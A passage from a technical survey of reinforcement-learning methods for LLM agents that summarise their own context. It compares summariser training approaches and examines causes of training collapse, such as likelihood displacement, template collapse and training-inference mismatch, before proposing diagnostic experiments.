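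where n_g is the number of segments in attempt g and ρ_{g,i} is the importance ratio for segment i. The shared advantage gives early searches credit for supplying the summariser with useful material. But an attempt with three segments also counts three times as much as an attempt with one. If one attempt succeeds in a single segment and seven fail after three segments each, the failures together weigh three times as much as the success.

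Wu and colleagues trained three sizes of the WebSailor search agent on 1,000 questions. The table shows the agents' single-attempt scores, averaged across GAIA, BrowseComp and the Chinese version of BrowseComp.

| Training of the agent | Summariser during tests | 3B (%) | 7B (%) | 30B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12.4 | 16.9 | 27.2 |
| None | ReSumTool-30B | 18.6 | 22.2 | 29.1 |
| None | GPT-OSS-120B | 21.4 | 24.0 | 32.5 |
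| GRPO without summaries | ReSumTool-30B | 21.4 | 23.7 | 30.9 |
| GRPO with summaries | ReSumTool-30B | 22.5 | 27.3 | 33.4 |

Across the three sizes, adding summaries raised the average by 4.5 points, and training the agent to use them added another 4.4. (The paper's abstract gives the second gain as 8.2%, which does not match these scores.) Training without summaries also produced about 2 of those 4.4 points, so that part reflects better searching in general. Replacing ReSumTool-30B with the larger summariser added 2.7 points without training the agent, which means the fixed summariser was limiting the agent's scores.

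The same paper reports a training collapse that bears on FoldAct. Wu and colleagues also trained MEM1-style agents, which rewrite their own memory at every turn. The 30B agent improved, but training collapsed with the smaller models, even though the same models improved with the fixed summariser. Wu and colleagues blame format errors and the difficulty of the instructions for rewriting the memory. Those problems exist before the first update, so they can make training collapse without any feedback loop. Zhou and colleagues had also trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and reported no collapse. The ReSum runs themselves lasted only about 62 steps, so they don't rule out a later collapse.

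### Training a writer for a frozen agent

Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) do the reverse in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*. Their method, AdaCoM, trains a 4-billion-parameter manager to edit the context of a frozen agent. Before each of the agent's steps, the manager receives the context as a list of numbered messages. It can rewrite, merge or delete any of them, and the rest stay as they are. Because the agent is frozen, training updates don't change how it reads the context, so the manager never has to adapt to changes in the agent.

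The manager gets a reward for the agent's final answer and smaller rewards for individual steps. It loses points if the context grows too long, if an edit is invalid, or if the agent makes the same tool call twice in a row, which suggests that the manager removed something useful. On search tasks it gains points when the agent's next search finds a relevant document. Yi and colleagues normalise the two kinds of reward separately and combine them as

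A = A_outcome + αA_step,

where α sets the weight of the step rewards. They then normalise the sum. When all eight attempts at a question fail, A_outcome is zero, but A_step can still distinguish good edits from bad ones.

Each of four agents had a separately trained manager. The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, including results for a manager that could only summarise, and the average context length after AdaCoM's edits.

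| Frozen agent | No manager (%) | Summaries only (%) | AdaCoM (%) | Context length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 26.2 | 1,900 |
| Kimi-K2 | 18.6 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 3,400 |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8 | 32.2 | 36.7 | 5,200 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6 | 26.4 | 35.3 | 7,000 |

The managers kept more text for agents that were stronger without a manager, and summarising at every step made the strongest agent worse. The best way to write therefore depends on which agent reads the text. In joint training that agent keeps changing, so a style that suits it early on may not suit it later. But when Yi and colleagues paired managers with agents they had not trained with, 23 of 28 pairings still beat the agent alone. The average relative gain was 22%, compared with about 46% for the four original pairings.

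*CoMem* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2026) also removes the loop within an episode, at least during training. It first runs a coding agent with its full history and records every action. A 4-billion-parameter memory model then summarises the history up to a given step, leaving out the last few turns. The frozen agent reads the summary and those turns, then chooses an action. The memory model's reward is the similarity of that action to the recorded one. The new action is never executed, so a bad summary can't lead to worse contexts later. Like a consistency term, this reward compares behaviour in two contexts, but the agent's weights and the recorded actions are fixed, so only better summaries can improve the match.

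On SWE-bench Verified, training the memory model raised the score of DeepSWE, a 32-billion-parameter agent, from 29.9% to 41.0%, about the same as the 40.4% it reached with its full history. Two larger agents stayed more than six points below their full-history scores. Both did worse with summaries from the untrained memory model than with no summary. Qwen3-Coder-Max, for example, solved 42.2% of tasks with those summaries and 46.6% with only the recent turns.

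### Replaying the task from a single summary

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, leave all weights fixed and change only the prompt that tells the summariser what to keep. To find out which summaries did harm, they restore the environment to its state at a compaction. The agent then finishes the task several times from the old context and several times from the summary, with no further compaction. The harm done by the summary is

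H = Q(old context) − Q(summary),

where Q is the expected reward from that point on. They also count the extra steps the agent needs after reading the summary.

Min and colleagues prove that the sum of these values over an episode equals, on average, the total loss from compression. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success, its first summary lowers this to 70%, and its second to 40%. The two values of H are 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to the total loss of 0.4.

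They measured 197 summaries from 82 attempts at AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer applications, with nine continuations from each context. In the 15 failed attempts, 20 of the 67 summaries lowered the chance of success, 43 made no difference and 4 raised it. In the 67 successful attempts, 27 of the 130 summaries lowered it. Only 11 of the 197 summaries lowered it by more than half, but 151 made the rest of the task longer. With only nine continuations per context, some of the smaller differences will be due to chance.

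These counts are a rare measure of how badly a shared reward can assign credit. A method like SUPO would tend to discourage all 67 summaries in the failed attempts, even though 70% of them did no measurable harm. It would also tend to reinforce the 27 harmful summaries in the successful attempts.

The method, called PAIR, allocates most of its continuations to the summaries that look most harmful. A language model compares the contexts and continuations, works out what each summary got wrong, and revises the prompt. Min and colleagues generate five candidate prompts and choose among them by running complete tasks. The complete runs matter because a new prompt leads the agent into contexts the researchers have not examined. The same gap limits a surrogate objective in policy-gradient training.

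| Benchmark | Original prompt (%) | PAIR (%) | No compression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 78.6 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| OfficeBench (office software) | 76.5 | 81.1 | 82.1 |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 74.2 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

The τ²-Bench scores varied by about 8 points between runs, so that gain is uncertain. On AppWorld, the share of tasks solved in all three runs also rose, from 68.5% to 79.8%. The prompt changes only once, before the agent goes into use, so there is no feedback loop across updates. However, the method requires an environment that developers can restore exactly, which rules out most work on the live web.

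### A model that writes its own training targets

Every run collapsed in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a system with a different kind of loop. A single model acts, evaluates its actions and suggests better ones. These evaluations affect the agent only through training, and it never reads them while it works on a task. The loop therefore runs across updates and not within an episode.

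In one example, a customer-service agent may modify an order only once and is about to make the change the customer requested. When prompted to evaluate this action, the model predicts that the customer will ask for another change, which will fail. It is then prompted to revise the action, and it first asks whether the customer wants to change anything else. Training makes the model more likely to ask this question in the same situation when the evaluation is not in its context.

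Training also improves the predictions. Once the environment has replied, a slowly changing copy of the model writes a new prediction that combines the real reply with a forecast of what will follow, and training moves the original prediction towards it. The copy's weights move only 0.5% of the way towards the current model's at each update, which partly holds one side of the loop fixed.

Hong and colleagues report good results from runs they stopped before the score collapsed. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 0.42, compared with 0.31 for PPO and 0.32 for GRPO. When training continued long enough, the score fell to 0 in all their runs.

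They attribute this to forgetting. The model writes target predictions and revises actions only because it is prompted to, and no loss trains it to do either well. As its weights change, it follows these prompts less reliably and its training targets get worse. The policy loss is −log π(revised action | context), which makes a revision more likely whether or not it leads to success. The reward can discourage a bad revision only indirectly, through the evaluations. This may be why the damage was much greater than in CompactionRL's run with untrained summary tokens, where the reward still acted directly on the agent's other outputs.

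To prevent the collapse, Hong and colleagues added two KL penalties, one on the target predictions and one on the revised actions. Each compares the current model's output with what the initial model would produce from the same prompt. The score no longer collapsed and training could continue longer, but final performance did not improve significantly. They therefore left the penalties out of the standard method and stopped training early instead. The model may already have learned what it could from its own evaluations, and the penalties may also have kept it from becoming better at revising than it was at the start.

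### Old weights or a different context

These penalties compare new weights with old ones in the same context, whereas FoldAct's consistency term compares two contexts under the same weights. Suppose the search agent looks up the ruled-out painter with probability 0.50 after a summary that omits him and 0.05 after the full history. If training has changed neither probability, the penalty is zero and the consistency term is 0.83. If training then raises the full-history probability to 0.50, the consistency term falls to zero, while a penalty computed on the full history rises to 0.83.

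The result from Hong and colleagues is therefore no evidence for a consistency term. It makes a plain penalty for moving away from the initial model a more serious alternative for FoldAct, since such a penalty directly opposes a drift into repetition. But the penalty does not reliably prevent decline, as the agents trained with Continuous Context Management had a small one and still declined. Hong and colleagues applied theirs to the outputs that were deteriorating. The equivalent for an agent that compacts its context would be a penalty on its summaries alone, which would keep its summary writing close to the initial model's and leave its searches free to change.

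### The cost of a fixed side

*SUMONE* allows a rough estimate of how much performance is lost by keeping the writer fixed. Its summariser trains without any agent. A frozen model tries to reconstruct hidden parts of the old history from the summary, and the summariser gets a higher reward for better reconstructions. The table compares agents that use this summariser with agents that write their own summaries, before and after reinforcement learning.

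| Summaries | Search, before | Search, after | Coding, before | Coding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the agent | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Written by the fixed summariser | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

On search, the agents that wrote their own summaries gained 13 points and those with the fixed summariser gained 7. On coding, both gained 9. Joint training seems to have helped more on search, but the scores have no error bars, and the agents with the fixed summariser started with higher scores.

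The invented model of a writer and a reader suggests freezing one side temporarily, then training both. Joint training got stuck in this model when it started from w = 0.1 (the chance that the summary keeps the necessary fact) and r = 0.05 (the chance that the reader relies on it). If the reader is frozen at r = 0.05, w rises by 0.005 per update and reaches 0.3 after 40 updates. Joint training then succeeds because w + r exceeds the threshold of 0.3. If the reader stays frozen permanently, even perfect summaries raise the reward only to 0.335. A permanently frozen writer that keeps the fact 80% of the time limits the reward to 0.8.

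## Collapse in agents that do not compress their history

Reinforcement learning can also collapse when an agent keeps its full history, so a falling reward, repetitive text or an unstable KL curve isn't enough by itself to show that summaries caused the collapse. The closest case to FoldAct is *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, in which Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four search agents with GRPO. One agent started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as FoldAct's did, and both studies used questions from HotpotQA. The four agents took at most three turns per question and kept every turn in their context. All four collapsed within 300 steps, and FoldAct's run collapsed at step 173.

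### Correct answers that become less likely

GRPO should make correct attempts more probable, because they have positive advantages. Deng and colleagues found that it often failed to do so, which they call lazy likelihood displacement. For a correct attempt with actions y_0, …, y_T, it occurs when

Σ_t [ln π_new(y_t | c_t) − ln π_old(y_t | c_t)] ≤ ε,

where c_t is the context at turn t and ε is close to zero or negative.

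They describe three stages before the collapse. At first the reward rises while the likelihood of correct responses barely moves. From about step 60 to step 120 in their main example, the likelihood falls slowly, although the reward keeps rising and the gradients stay stable. After step 120 the likelihood drops sharply, the gradients explode, and the reward falls. The agent eventually writes random tokens. Its responses don't get longer, unlike those in FoldAct.

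The proposed cause is that failed attempts often contain good actions. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of failed attempts found the same documents as a successful attempt, but GRPO penalises every token of a failure. An invented example shows how this can hurt the successful attempt too. If one of five attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. Suppose that all five send the same query, treated here as one token. If the query had the same probability each time, the updates would cancel. But the push on a token is its advantage times one minus its probability, so unlikely tokens count for more. If the query had probability 0.9 in the success and 0.6 in the failures, the pushes are

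2 × (1 − 0.9) = +0.2

4 × (−0.5) × (1 − 0.6) = −0.8.

The model represents these contexts in similar ways, so an update in one carries over to the others, and the good query becomes less likely in all of them. Lower probabilities then give later failures more weight. Deng and colleagues call this feedback loop across updates a death spiral. It resembles the one alleged in FoldAct but can occur without summaries.

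In a direct test between steps 120 and 140, a single update to a saved model made correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions that had both correct and incorrect attempts. This confirms that displacement occurs, but a particular correct response can also become less likely for harmless reasons, such as the model learning other ways to phrase it.

Their remedy is better evidence of a causal role. It penalizes tokens that have become less likely since the policy collected the batch. The penalty applies only to attempts with an advantage of zero or more, and only to actions whose total log-probability has fallen. In one comparison, training without the penalty collapsed around step 200, and a penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220. With a weight of 0.2, training was still stable at step 500. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers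 on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with likelihood penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 |

The first model tended to search only once. A variant with a weaker penalty on the final answer searched more and scored higher, at 0.440. The GRPO scores come from an earlier paper's best checkpoints before collapse, so some of the gains may reflect longer training.

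This penalty compares the new and old policies in the same context, and never compares a summary with the history behind it. Its success with an agent so similar to FoldAct's supports the idea that the consistency term worked as a general regulariser. The training setup already included an ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which had not been enough.

### Varied reasoning that ignores the task

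An agent's reasoning can also stop depending on the task while still looking varied. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. Developers often monitor entropy, which measures how varied a model's outputs are, but entropy can miss this failure. If X is the context and Z the reasoning, then

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, and H(Z | X) is the variety that remains when the context is fixed. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on its context.

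Suppose an agent gets two questions equally often and has four lines of reasoning. If it picks uniformly at random from all four for either question, H(Z | X) is 2 bits and I(X; Z) is zero. If it reserves a different two for each question and picks between them with equal probability, both quantities are 1 bit. The total is 2 bits in both cases, but the agent that ignores the question has the higher entropy for a given question.

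To estimate the mutual information, Wang and colleagues compute the model's probability for each piece of reasoning in a batch given each prompt in that batch. They then count how often the probability is highest for the prompt that produced the reasoning. With 64 prompts, reasoning that did not depend on its prompt would match about 1.6% of the time.

Wang and colleagues trained mainly Qwen2.5-3B, for up to 400 updates, on tasks that included puzzles, web searches and shopping. The matching score fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the score had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy, so it is a useful warning sign but a weak predictor. Outputs became shorter in all eight environments where they tracked length, whereas outputs in FoldAct became longer.

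They attribute template collapse to tasks on which all attempts earn similar rewards, which leaves the advantages close to zero. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, still apply equally to every task. To fix this, they rank the tasks in each batch by reward variance and keep the top ones until these account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. With PPO, success rose from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid. With GRPO, success on FrozenLake fell by 3 points.

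In a test of this explanation, four Sokoban agents each trained on a different quarter of the tasks, ranked by reward variance. From highest to lowest variance, the agents succeeded 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% of the time, and the mutual-information measure fell from 0.95 to 0.73. Another result fits the explanation less well. When training kept every task but only the best and worst attempts at each, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while the measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

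Template collapse complicates the use of both KL terms that might stabilise FoldAct. The penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model is suspected of contributing to template collapse. The consistency term could be low even for an agent with template collapse, as it would be for one that repeats the same phrase in every context.

### A coding model that rises and falls

Collapse can also occur without search results or earlier turns. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and rewarded correct programs. The success rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. The problems came from a fixed set, so bad outputs could not make later tasks worse. Lin believes that training first strengthened useful habits, then narrowed the model to brittle patterns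 that had earned rewards.

That curve comes from one run, and the scores at individual steps appear to be very noisy. Lin restarted training for 20 steps from three checkpoints:

| Restarted from | Success at last step (%) | Average over the restart (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 81 | 27 |
| Step 100 | 77 | 31 |
| Step 150 | 0 | 24 |

Lin concludes from the last-step scores that the model could not recover from step 150, but the averages are nearly the same. Other measurements also conflict. Models trained for five stages of 20 steps scored 12.3% on held-out Python problems, down from 25.0% before training. In a separate evaluation on problems as difficult as those in the training set, models trained for five stages scored 41.5%. The decline may be real, but its size is uncertain.

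KL penalties did not prevent collapse. In 50-step runs from the original model, success peaked at 100% and ended at 6% without a penalty, 7% with a fixed penalty and 0% with one that Lin strengthened between stages. Switching to GRPO barely changed the average drop from peak to end in each 20-step stage, which was 16.5 points instead of 17.6. The highest of 20 noisy scores will usually exceed the last one, so part of that drop would appear even in a stable run.

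### Two programs that disagree about the same model

Another proposed cause is a mismatch between two programs. Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers and order calculations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update then treats the text as if it came from a slightly different policy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) blamed this mismatch for the collapse of four GRPO runs in which Qwen3-14B-Base used tools over several turns. They have since narrowed their claims to the runs that support them.

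The average difference in token probability is tiny, but a few tokens can differ greatly. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the generating program and only 0.01 in the training program, in sequences where the other tokens' probabilities differed by about 0.001. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components for each token, because a rounding difference can change which components they use.

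*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the strongest causal evidence in this section. It introduces VeXact, a generating program whose probabilities exactly match the training program's, and compares it with vLLM, a standard generating program. On mathematics problems, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with vLLM began to decline after step 280, and its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753. A smaller model trained with GRPO also declined with vLLM and stayed stable with VeXact, and repeats with two other seeds gave the same result.

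Results from that smaller model also show that a KL curve is an unreliable warning of collapse. In one version of the vLLM run, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, but the estimated KL divergence between the new and old policies stayed close to that of the stable run. The divergence in the FoldAct curve is undefined, so the curve can neither confirm nor rule out a mismatch.

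Mismatch may also be partly a symptom. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that mismatch grew along with gradient noise, and that a learning rate ten times lower suppressed it. Their 4-billion-parameter model's responses roughly tripled in length around step 100, and its accuracy collapsed around step 300. In FoldAct's run, responses also lengthened well before the collapse. Zhang and colleagues stabilised training by lowering the learning rate in stages after the surge in length. These findings are compatible with the VeXact result, since large updates could move the weights to where rounding differences matter more, and the mismatch could then make the next updates worse.

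The obvious correction is to multiply each token's update by the ratio of its probability in the training program to its probability in the generating program. If those probabilities were 0.4 and 0.01, the update would be multiplied by 40. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that exact correction could make the error bound for the gradient more than twenty times as large as with no correction. Most methods therefore cap the ratio, which brings back some bias. Only one of the corrections that Zhang and colleagues tried prevented the collapse, and most of the others just delayed it.

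The tokens in an agent's history can also differ from those the model generated. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes software that converts the model's output to text to find a tool call, then converts the conversation back to tokens for the next turn, which can change the tokens. Compaction can introduce the same error, because the software copies each summary into a new prompt.

Tool-using agents can also lose their output format before their skill. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), small models began to confuse the marker that opens a tool call with the one that ends a turn, until they mostly produced the two markers with nothing between them. Training on examples of tool use before reinforcement learning made collapse less likely. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) instead attributes collapse to credit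 assignment that ignores the transitions between steps.

### Why these agents are imperfect controls

The search agents of Deng and colleagues and the multi-turn agents in *RAGEN-2* still read their own earlier queries and reasoning. Self-conditioning therefore happens within each episode, as in the running-sum experiment, and across updates. None of the original evidence is deleted, so these agents' collapses show that deletion isn't necessary for a collapse, but self-written text may still have contributed.

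The coding and mathematics cases are cleaner because the model answers a fixed problem and reads only the response it is writing. But they differ from FoldAct in more ways, including the task and often the algorithm.

Nor do any of these cases show that compaction is harmless. It could make an existing instability worse or bring on a collapse sooner.

### Measurements that could separate the causes

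A first test would extend the earlier before-and-after comparison by swapping writers and readers. Developers would give the version saved before the fall (old) and the one saved after it (new) the same unfinished tasks at the point of compaction. Each version would write a summary, then try to finish the task twice, once from its own summary and once from the other's. If an attempt needs more compactions, the version that wrote its first summary should write those too. The success rates below are invented to illustrate three possible outcomes.

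| Writer | Reader | Writing got worse (%) | Reading got worse (%) | The two clash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| New | Old | 20 | 48 | 45 |
| Old | New | 48 | 20 | 45 |
| New | New | 18 | 18 | 10 |

In the last column, each change alone lowers the score by 5 points, but together they lower it by 40. This would resemble the earlier worked example, in which a new reader relied more on a writer that had become worse. With 200 tasks, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so detecting small effects would take many more tasks or repeated attempts.

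Another test is to have the new version continue from the full history. If it does as badly with the full history as with the old summaries, the damage is not limited to how it reads summaries, and likelihood displacement or a software mismatch becomes more plausible.

Swapping shows which ability declined, but not why. A second test would have a frozen copy of the starting model write the summaries throughout training. If the agent still collapsed at about the same step, changes in summary writing could not be the cause. If it stayed stable, the result would be harder to interpret, because freezing the writer also removes the summary tokens from the loss.

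Each run of this test can continue from a saved checkpoint instead of starting from the beginning. At FoldAct's published speed without the consistency loss, ten continuations of 50 steps would take about 14 hours. They should branch from several checkpoints, since one saved shortly before the collapse may already be damaged.

Developers could also record the following measurements throughout training:

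| Measurement | Early change | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of saved correct actions in their original contexts | Falls while reward still rises | Likelihood displacement |
| Entropy, and how well reasoning matches its context | Entropy stays high while matching gets worse | Template collapse |
| Largest probability gap between the two programs | Grows before reward falls | Generation-training mismatch |
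| Success of a frozen reader given each checkpoint's summaries | Falls before other abilities do | Worse summary writing |

The matching test would also work on summaries, by checking whether each summary is more probable after its own history than after any of the others. The histories should come from different attempts at the same question. Otherwise a summary could match by naming the painter, even if it left out everything the agent had learned about him.

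The order in which these measurements change would narrow the list of possible causes, but one problem can cause another, as the link between large updates and mismatch suggests. Developers would therefore need to remove the suspected causes one at a time. For example, they could repeat the run with matched generating and training programs while leaving the summaries and their rewards unchanged.
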